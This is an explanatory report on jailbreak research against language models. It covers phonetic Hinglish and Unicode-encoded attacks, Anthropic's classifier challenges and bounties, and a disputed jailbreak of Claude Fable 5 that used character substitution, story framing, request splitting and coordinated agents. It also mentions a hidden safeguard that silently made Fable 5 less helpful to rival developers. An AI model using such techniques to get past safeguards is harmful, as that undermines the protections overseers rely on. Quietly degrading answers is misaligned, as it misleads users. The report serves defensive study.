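DeepSeek therefore had filters outside the model, and altered spelling could get past them. But the Tank Man answer does not prove that a filter was the only barrier, because DeepSeek had also trained censorship into at least one of its models, R1. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the company's filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock answer favourable to China in the rest.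 The paper's example, about Taiwan, begins with almost the same words as the answer The Guardian got from the app.

The app's refusals may therefore have come mainly from filters, and its answer on Taiwan from the model's weights. A request for strange spelling could weaken both kinds of censorship at once. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, suggests separating the two by comparing a model's behaviour with and without the extra training while keeping the external filters fixed. It would be easier here to keep the model and remove the filters, by sending the Tank Man requests to a downloaded copy.

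### Phonetic spelling in Hinglish

While DeepSeek's users mostly disguised the answer, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) disguised the request in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, using Hinglish, an informal mixture of Hindi and English. They took 460 harmful questions in 23 categories from three existing test sets and rewrote each one as a hypothetical scenario in English. In a second version, they replaced some of the English with Hindi in Latin letters. In a third, they also misspelled the sensitive words by hand in ways that kept them sounding right.

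The researchers sent all three versions to four fairly small models at six settings of randomness. GPT-4o mini, one of the four, also judged the answers. The table shows the average share of answers that it counted as harmful. The last column shows how many of the answers to the misspelled version were on topic, excluding refusals.

| | English | Hinglish | Hinglish with phonetic spelling | On-topic answers, phonetic spelling |
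|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Mixing the languages made all four models more likely to give harmful answers. Misspelling the sensitive words increased this effect for GPT-4o mini and Llama but not for Gemma or Mistral, which went off topic much more often. Their off-topic answers resemble the "relevance curse", in which models give less relevant answers to harmful prompts in low-resource languages.

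Familiar jailbreak prompts did not strengthen the attack on the two more resistant models. Adding AIM or one of three other role-play prompts reduced GPT-4o mini's rate for the misspelled version from 50% to between 0% and 18%. Those models had probably learned to recognise such prompts, so adding one made the attack easier to detect.

GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, which is a weakness, although its verdicts agreed well with those of three human volunteers on samples from two of the models. The four models also date from 2024. The newest system in the study was Nano Banana Pro, an image generator based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It produced harmful images for 45% of the English requests, 48% of the Hinglish ones and 65% of those with phonetic spelling. These results show that the vulnerability had not disappeared, but they are limited evidence of how the strongest text models of 2026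 respond. The study did not test Claude Fable 5, which Pliny claimed to have jailbroken partly by substituting characters.

### Does tokenization cause the failure?

Aswal and Jaiswal attribute this to the tokenizer. A common word such as "design" is often a single token, while "dezain" would break into fragments that also occur in many unrelated words. If refusal training has made a model respond to the tokens of certain dangerous words, the fragments of a misspelled one may not trigger a refusal.

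To test this, they applied integrated gradients to Llama 3 8B. This technique estimates how much each token in a request contributes to a particular reply, in this case a refusal. The sensitive words had high scores in plain English requests, and in Hinglish requests that kept those words in English with normal spelling. When the words were misspelled, they broke into fragments with low scores.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers examined one model and chose requests for which misspelling had worked well, so they could not tell whether the same fragmentation happens when the attack fails. In their printed example, one sensitive English word had also become a Hindi word, so the language had changed as well as the spelling. Misspelling a word also both changes its tokens and makes it unfamiliar. Refusal training may have included few texts written this way,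 which could explain the attack's success regardless of tokenization.

According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Geh and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of tokenization by keeping every character the same and changing only how the text was split. They found that unusual splits could preserve a request's meaning and still get past a model's safety training, so tokenization can cause a failure by itself. However, ordinary users cannot choose how a chatbot splits text, and the result does not show how much of the Hinglish effect comes from tokenization.

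### Garbled text that models can read

If unfamiliar tokens were enough to prevent refusal, text in meaningless-looking symbols should work very well as a jailbreak. In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) tested 14 models on such text, replacing the letters of a harmless instruction, to say "abracadabra", with characters from distant parts of Unicode, including Byzantine musical notation. The replacements followed a regular pattern, but a person would not be able to read the result. Many leading models could still follow the instruction in some of these encodings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so best by a wide margin.

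Erziev then encoded harmful requests for three models, using only encodings that each model had already read correctly, and added instructions meant to discourage refusal.

| | Requests tested | Attempts allowed per request | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 50 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 10 | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 3 | 40% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 50 chances to fail on each request, so it resisted far better than the percentages alone suggest. For GPT-4o mini, a 40% success rate over three attempts works out to about 16% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The same model gave harmful answers 50% of the time to phonetic Hinglish, which is much closer to ordinary writing. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the comparison suggests that stranger text does not always make a better jailbreak.

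Erziev was surprised by how resilient the models were. One possible reason is that a model has to decode such text before it can answer, and its refusal training may then work as usual. Erziev guesses that the models can read the text at all because traces of the original letters survive tokenization, but calls this pure speculation.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows a much tidier comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one to the other without changing a word. "Garden" is "bašta" in Latin and "башта" in Cyrillic. Karne (2026) used this in *One Language, Two Scripts* to test whether models represent meaning separately from script. In Google's Gemma models, the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share no tokens.

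Karne used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each pair of sentences, Karne calculated

overlap = features active for both sentences / features active for at least one

If one sentence activates 80 features and another activates 70, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50 / (80 + 70 − 50), or 0.5. These are the averages for 30 sets of sentences and five models:

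| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script (English included) | 0.54 |
| A Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The two scripts had no tokens in common, so shared tokens cannot explain this. The effect was also stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21.

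This finding, that different tokens led to similar internal features, is compatible with the lower refusal rates in the Hinglish study. GPT-4o mini and Llama also understood the misspelled Hinglish, and nearly all their answers were on topic. But understanding a request did not guarantee a refusal, just as Ifebi and colleagues found with translated requests. Tokenization alone is therefore too simple an explanation. Whether the model connects the meaning of a request to refusal may matter more.

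The comparison is limited because the models had probably seen plenty of both Serbian scripts, which are common in everyday writing, while a deliberately misspelled word may be rare. Karne also used harmless sentences and did not measure refusals. Sending the same harmful requests in both scripts would be a more direct test, because any difference in refusals could not come from the choice of words.

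### Normalizing characters

The simplest defence is to convert unusual characters to standard ones before anything else processes the text. NFKC, a common Unicode procedure for this, turns circled, bold and extra-wide letters into plain ones. XGLM, one of the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite*, does this automatically, and its model's accuracy fell by only 11% on decorative characters, compared with an average of 53%.

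NFKC would not repair the altered "garden", however, because the Cyrillic "а" is a separate letter from the Latin "a". A company would need a list of look-alikes to replace it, and applying that list everywhere would damage ordinary Cyrillic text. The Serbian word "сан", meaning "dream", would end up with two Latin letters and one Cyrillic. A gentler rule would change only words that mix scripts, but it would still alter English brand names to which Russian speakers have added Russian endings.

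Even NFKC loses information. It turns "x²" into "x2", and Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a model whose tokenizer uses it cannot reproduce the original formatting. A company can avoid this by giving the normalized copy only to the safety classifier and the original to the main model. Neither method helps with phonetic spelling, because "dezain" contains only standard Latin letters.

### Classifying decoded text

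A system can also rewrite a message in plain language and classify the result. This could help with Hinglish, which ordinary classifiers handle badly. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful English requests but only 7.39% of the misspelled Hinglish ones.

The decoder adds time and expense, and its mistakes would mostly affect people who write informally in languages other than English. Many Hindi words have no agreed spelling in Latin letters, and some of the spellings people use match English words. "Main", for example, is a common way to type the Hindi word for "I". The decoder also has to match the main model's abilities. Wei and colleagues argued this about safety mechanisms in general, and Erziev found that even closely related models differed in which encodings they could read.

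Blocking any text that looks strange would avoid the need to decode it, but would also block many harmless messages. Some filters measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful Hinglish requests had an average perplexity of 420, compared with 440 for harmless requests in the same style. A limit strict enough to stop the attacks would also have stopped most of the harmless messages. Erziev likewise considers blocking most of Unicode hardly a solution, and doing so would shut out many people who don't write in Latin letters.

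### Checking answers as well as requests

A disguised request often produces an answer in ordinary language, which is easier to check than the request. Aswal and Jaiswal found that checking the output helped with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, another of Google's image generators. When they switched from English to Hinglish, the model refused far less often, but Google's moderation filter blocked more of the harmful results. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 30% in English to 19% in Hinglish, and was 25% with phonetic spelling.

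Output checks fail when the attacker can disguise the answer too, as DeepSeek's users did. They can also be inconsistent. Ablove and colleagues counted 349 cases in which one of the five Chinese services blocked its answer to a question at least once in five trials. The service blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases. The model words its answer differently each time, and some versions don't contain whatever triggers the filter.

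A false alarm at this stage takes away an answer that the user has already begun to read. A company can hold the answer back until the check is complete, but then everybody waits longer. The wait may be longest for people who use non-Latin scripts, because tokenizers often split their languages into more tokens than English, and the classifier has to process them all.

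## Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online behind new safety classifiers and invited anyone to break them. It had already offered red-teamers money to attack an earlier version in private for two months, and none had found a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

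### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" lists, in plain English, the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the method, includes a version for chemical weapons. That version forbids help with obtaining or producing certain restricted chemicals but permits dozens of related topics, such as the chemistry of cooking, batteries and perfume. Without the permitted topics, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

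The researchers used the list to produce training examples automatically. A language model without refusal training wrote questions on every topic, permitted and forbidden, and answered them. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate another set of examples.

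The translations and altered styles address mismatched generalization, because developers can use software to put the same forbidden question into as many forms as they think of. Adding more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks. The method also worked to some extent on unfamiliar attacks. In an automated test that included techniques missing from the training examples, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers.

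An input classifier checked the request and an output classifier checked the answer. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block requests for a coded reply, because the output classifier did not receive the request and might not recognise the code. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set limit. It usually did so early enough, but in a test on about 10,000 jailbreak answers, 117 had already revealed harmful details when it stopped them.

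### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the private test through HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got Claude to answer them all. An AI grader compared the detail in each answer with that in answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points.

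None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task. Anthropic cautiously reports "over 3,000", based on the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

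This is less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses nearly half of all messages is much harder to get past, but few people would put up with it.

Many of the best attacks also exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues had named DAN and Pliny's "God-Mode" as examples of universal jailbreaks, but no successful attack used God-Mode or other established universal techniques.

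One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then discovered that its servers had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, though a real attacker would still have received the text.

The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose somebody completes each step with a probability of 95% when the chatbot gives full details and 50% when it gives about half. The researchers assumed, from their most successful red-teamer's results, that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full details 60% of the time and half the details otherwise. The chance of completing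 one step is then

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

With the classifiers, the chance of completing every step in a ten-step process is 0.77^10, or about 7%. With an unprotected model, it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The per-step probabilities are assumptions, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. A real person who made a mistake could ask another question and try again, so the classifiers would probably help less than these figures suggest.

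### Eight levels in seven days

The public challenge ran until 10 February and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An AI grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

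Anthropic usually gives figures only for people who passed at least one level, to leave out those with little experience of jailbreaking.

| | Everyone who tried | People who passed at least one level |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13,960 | 339 |
| Chats | more than 800,000 | more than 300,000 |
| Estimated hours | more than 10,000 | about 3,700 |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, as The Decoder (2025) reported, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed them all, but without a universal jailbreak. By the end of the challenge, four entries had succeeded. Valen Tagliabue finished first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, had the only method that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic rated Hunter Senft-Grupp's method as borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and Senft-Grupp had to supply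 parts of the last answer. Andres Aldana also passed every level. Anthropic gave prizes to all four entries, totalling $55,000.

The most successful techniques included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing revealing words with innocent ones.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use a grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix a weakness once it found one. But a real attacker would have more than a week and no reason to report a success.

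The public challenge differed too much from the professionals' test to show that the public had beaten a system the professionals could not. Far more people took part, they got instant feedback, and they needed answers to eight questions instead of ten. Anthropic had also been reworking the classifiers to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may have made them easier to get past.

### The interface fault and Pliny's objection

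Pliny tried the challenge on its first day. In *Jailbreaking AGI*, the December 2025 podcast interview, Pliny recalled getting through about four levels with a modified version of an old "god mode" prompt. The website then failed to show a new question. Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, and the grader kept accepting it until the final message appeared.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, published on launch day, confirms that a fault in the interface let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Pliny posted a video of it. According to Pliny, Anthropic fixed the fault, said its servers showed no winner yet, and invited people to continue. Pliny was back at the first level and saw little reason to start again.

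Pliny also criticised the grader, which seemed to pass bad answers and fail good ones. Anthropic found some errors too. The grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that marking everything again would have changed 0.26% of the results. It also rechecked the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. The 0.26% estimate comes from running an AI grader again, so it does not show how often the grader would disagree with a chemist.

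One of the podcast's hosts suggested that Anthropic had changed the rules by asking for the same jailbreak at every level, but VentureBeat's launch-day article had already described the task as beating all eight levels with one jailbreak. Pliny more reasonably asked what counts as one jailbreak when the questions change and the attack takes several messages. Anthropic had to make a judgement about this in Senft-Grupp's case, which was borderline.

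Pliny objected mainly to Anthropic keeping the data. Thousands of people were attacking the system for free, and Anthropic could use their attempts to improve its product while other researchers learned nothing from them. Pliny refused to continue unless the company made the data public, and still refused after it offered prizes. Anthropic had said openly that it wanted the data to improve its classifiers. It later published the types of technique that had worked but, according to Pliny, never released the data.

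The prizes addressed the complaint about unpaid work, at least for the winners, but not the one about access. Anthropic had an obvious reason to hold back the successful chats, which contained detailed answers about chemical weapons. That reason is much weaker for the failed attempts, which could still have helped other companies train filters. Pliny told the podcast that a delay before publication would be acceptable.

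### The cost of false alarms

The improved classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct blocks.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifiers block 95% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones.

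harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

The classifiers classify more than 99% of all requests correctly, but about 98% of the requests they block are harmless. The next table keeps the other invented figures and varies only the false-alarm rate, using rates close to those Anthropic has reported for different versions.

| Harmless requests blocked, as a share | Similar to | Harmless requests blocked, out of a million requests | Harmful requests as a share of those blocked |
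|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | The prototype in the private bounty | 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% | An improved version covering the same weapons | 17,400 | 0.5% |
| 0.4% | The improved version for chemical weapons only | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | The system of January 2026 | 500 | 16% |

Whether stopping 95 harmful requests justifies 4,000 false alarms depends on what those requests could lead to. Many people would accept that many false alarms to block requests about nerve gas, but hardly anybody would to block rude jokes. This is a good reason to limit such classifiers to a few very dangerous subjects. Anthropic later chose to accept some false alarms with Claude Fable 5 as a safety margin.

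Sharma and colleagues also found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would run into false alarms more often than average. The average increase of 0.38% is itself uncertain, because it amounts to only 19 of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A company pays this extra cost on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless.

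### The successor of January 2026

Anthropic continued to pay for attacks after the challenge. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found four ways to get past separate input and output classifiers on that model. Each method worked on all eight target questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and the methods took an average of 27 hours each. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first generation, presumably the one from the public challenge, so it understates how often the older design failed.

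Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier to replace the earlier pair of classifiers, but it used 50% more compute. Putting a smaller classifier in front of it reduced the compute, but the smaller one had to process everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside Claude itself. For each token,

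probe score = **w** · **a** + b

where **a** is the list of internal numbers that Claude produces as it processes the text, **w** is a list of weights learned from harmful and harmless examples, and b is a constant. A high score means that the numbers resemble those for harmful exchanges. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to set it off.

Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

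When the probe's score passes a limit, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination was more accurate than either part because the two tended to make different mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

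A probe could be especially useful against ciphers and strange spellings because it uses Claude's own processing of the text and does not depend on a small external classifier being able to decode it. It may help less in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, where Ifebi and colleagues found only a weak internal signal of harm in small open models. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for such languages.

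The comparison covers four designs. A "serious attack" is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Serious attacks found | Red-teaming attempts | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
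| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design had the lowest rate of serious attacks, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on only one success. If the design had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, red-teamers would have found about four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts on average. Assuming successes occur independently, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Between the two tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, which should have made the later test harder for the defence. Still, nobody got answers to all eight questions, even at half the detail.

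The fall in cost is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. Part of that difference arises because Opus 4 is a more expensive model, so the same filter makes up a smaller share of the total. The table compares the designs directly, and there the cost still falls by more than 96%.

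Anthropic overstates how much its new system reduced refusals. It reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The new system also refuses slightly more than the two designs that came between.

Anthropic has since made the search for universal jailbreaks permanent. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people Anthropic accepts on HackerOne can submit reports at any time and get free access to a model to attack.

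## Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's rebuttal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, protected by probes and classifiers like those it had developed after its public challenge. The next day Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. Anthropic replied that Pliny's posts did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny's full transcripts and Anthropic's server records could have settled most of the argument, but the public had little more than screenshots.

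### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the public version's classifiers, which look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. When one is triggered in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

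These classifiers cover only some of the subjects Anthropic restricts. On others, such as psychological manipulation, Fable 5 depends more on its refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test of harmful requests in seven languages, made without jailbreaks. When Fable 5 had no system prompt, about 3% of its answers helped with the harm.

Before the launch, several groups attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful hacking requests, and none worked. But red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two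 more days of work, they sometimes got it through several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to finish one.

Anthropic published these results with the model and said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. An experienced jailbreaker could therefore quite plausibly get some forbidden answers by the second day.

### Pliny's announcement

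SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents working together and claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the techniques included substituting Unicode characters, putting a request in a very long context, presenting it as part of a story or document, and splitting it into smaller pieces.

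All these techniques were already well known. The agents may have mattered more, because software can try variations and respond to refusals much faster than a person can. Anthropic's system card counts attacks by groups of agents as jailbreaks, so using agents did not disqualify Pliny's method.

Some security writers accepted the claim at once. In a very short post titled *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that within days people had got past the restriction on creating cyberattacks, but he offered no test of his own.

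### Getting past refusals or getting past classifiers

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so persuading the model does not switch them off.

This is mostly right, but the classifiers are less separate from the model than the reply suggests. The first stage of the cybersecurity safeguard is a probe that uses Claude's own internal activations, so a disguise that changes how Claude represents a request could weaken both Claude's refusal and the probe.

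The classifiers' decisions on Pliny's exact messages would show whether Anthropic was right, but only Anthropic had those records. A screenshot could show that the model had complied, but not how a classifier had scored the exchange. If Fable 5 gave detailed help with a cyberattack and nothing blocked it, the classifiers failed. If it explained how to manipulate somebody psychologically, there may have been no relevant classifier to defeat.

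The two sides also used different definitions of a jailbreak. Anthropic said a true jailbreak must bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous, such as developing a biological weapon. Under the usual definition, getting past refusal training is enough, because that training is a safeguard. Anthropic included safety training in its list of safeguards that July and wrote that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviours. By this broader definition, Pliny could have jailbroken Fable 5 without defeating any classifier.

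### Which model wrote the answers

Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate, since it takes over when a classifier is triggered, but one of Pliny's other agents could also have written some of them. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in its bounty programme, which let participants use other models but required the model under attack to do all the important intellectual work.

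Which model produced each output should have been the easiest point to check, because Anthropic's apps tell users when another model has answered. In the API, which lets other software use the model, a triggered classifier normally blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can instead choose automatic fallback to another model, and the response then records the switch. Pliny could have published the complete responses, or Anthropic could have matched its records to each screenshot. In SecurityWeek's account, Anthropic did not say which outputs it meant or how many there were.

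Fable 5 briefly had a safeguard that, without notice, made it less helpful to people developing rival frontier models. Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback. The original safeguard did not apply to the subjects in Pliny's screenshots, but it shows that even an honest user could not always tell how safeguards had affected an answer.

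An answer from Opus 4.8 could still be harmful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. This limits how much the model can help an attacker but doesn't make it more likely to refuse.

### Whether the information was already public

According to Anthropic, the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information available elsewhere, so they offered no meaningful uplift. To check this, specialists would have to compare the full answers with what an attacker could find without the model. Anthropic had run a similar comparison on an unprotected version of the model, giving seven chemists access to it and three others only the internet. Nobody published such a test of Pliny's outputs.

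Screenshots are a poor substitute for complete answers, because an answer's opening can mislead in either direction. Souly and colleagues found that a GPT-4 answer about explosives began alarmingly but gave useless advice. A later study of Fable 5 and related models found many answers that began by refusing and then gave the forbidden information. If the answers were as dangerous as claimed, Pliny had a good reason not to publish them in full, but this left readers unable to judge them.

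Nguyen and colleagues point out that harmful advice may need to be correct and usable to count as a success, whereas harassing text can be harmful in itself. Anthropic's argument about public availability is therefore strongest for chemistry and explosives, and would be much weaker if a model had written abusive messages for somebody to send.

Anthropic added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anybody getting past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Only Anthropic could carry out such a review. The review could find only attacks that the company's monitoring detected, and it depended on the company's view of what was genuinely dangerous. The UK institute's results show that people could get past the safeguards, at least for single questions.

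Pliny probably got Fable 5 to give some answers it should have refused, without showing that the classifiers had failed on anything very dangerous. That is much less than "liberating" the model, but Anthropic's reply did not rule out a less serious jailbreak.

### The published system prompt

Pliny also posted what they described as Fable 5's full system prompt. Alphasignalai's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that the text was 1,585 lines long and appeared the day before the jailbreak screenshots. Much of it covered the tools the model could use. It also described the model's personality, when it should refuse, and what happened when a classifier was triggered. VPNCentral noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the text was genuine or complete.

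Anthropic does not count such leaks as safety failures. In July it wrote that it does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompts, and added, "we even publish them ourselves". This is only partly true, because Willison found that the published prompt for Fable 5.1, a successor released in September, left out sections on tools and features. A leaked prompt can therefore contain text that Anthropic has not made public.

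Outsiders can check part of a leak against the published prompt. They could test the rest by seeing whether people working separately get the same wording from the model, since a model making up its instructions would be unlikely to invent the same long text every time.

The prompt does contain some safety rules. When testers found the model too willing to give specific advice about taking illegal drugs, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt and put off changing the model's training. Someone who knows how such a rule is worded can look for ways around it. But developers who use the API can leave out Anthropic's prompt, and knowing its contents doesn't disable a classifier. The leak therefore adds little support to Pliny's claim to have jailbroken the model.

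### 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks

Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting weaknesses in AI systems, tested Fable 5 against jailbreaks already in its catalogue. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked against Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5.

Testing of Fable 5 ended early because Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June to comply with a US government order. (Hall blamed Pliny's jailbreak for the order, though a report from Amazon was also involved.) Hall therefore called 11 a minimum and expected it to rise once researchers could use the model again. It is unclear how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried by then, so the three numbers may not be comparable. If 0DIN had not finished, part of the fall from 91 to 11 only reflects the shorter test.

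The count would probably fall even if newer models were no better at resisting new attacks, because catalogued jailbreaks are ones that worked on some earlier model, and developers can train against the ones they learn about. The count is a good test of whether Anthropic has dealt with old weaknesses, and Fable 5 did well on it. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so the counts cannot be converted into percentages.

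Even the percentage of catalogued jailbreaks that work on a model would differ from its attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that get through. Suppose researchers try 200 known jailbreaks on 1,000 harmful requests. On one model, only one jailbreak works, but it unblocks 900 of the requests, so the catalogue count is 1 and the attack success rate is 90%. On another, 100 jailbreaks work, but they all unblock the same ten requests, so the count is 100 and the rate is 1%. Most people would consider the second model much safer.

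### Automated attacks on 7,826 requests

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, measured success rates at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy and fraud to cybersecurity and child safety. An AI model without refusal training attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1, using up to four kinds of attack:

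- Tree search writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising ones and develops them further.
- Repeated rewriting changes a prompt again and again in response to the target's refusals.
- Persuasion rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and does not react to the answer.
- Fixed disguises apply one of six ready-made changes, such as a cipher, Base64 or a role-play in the style of DAN.

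Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
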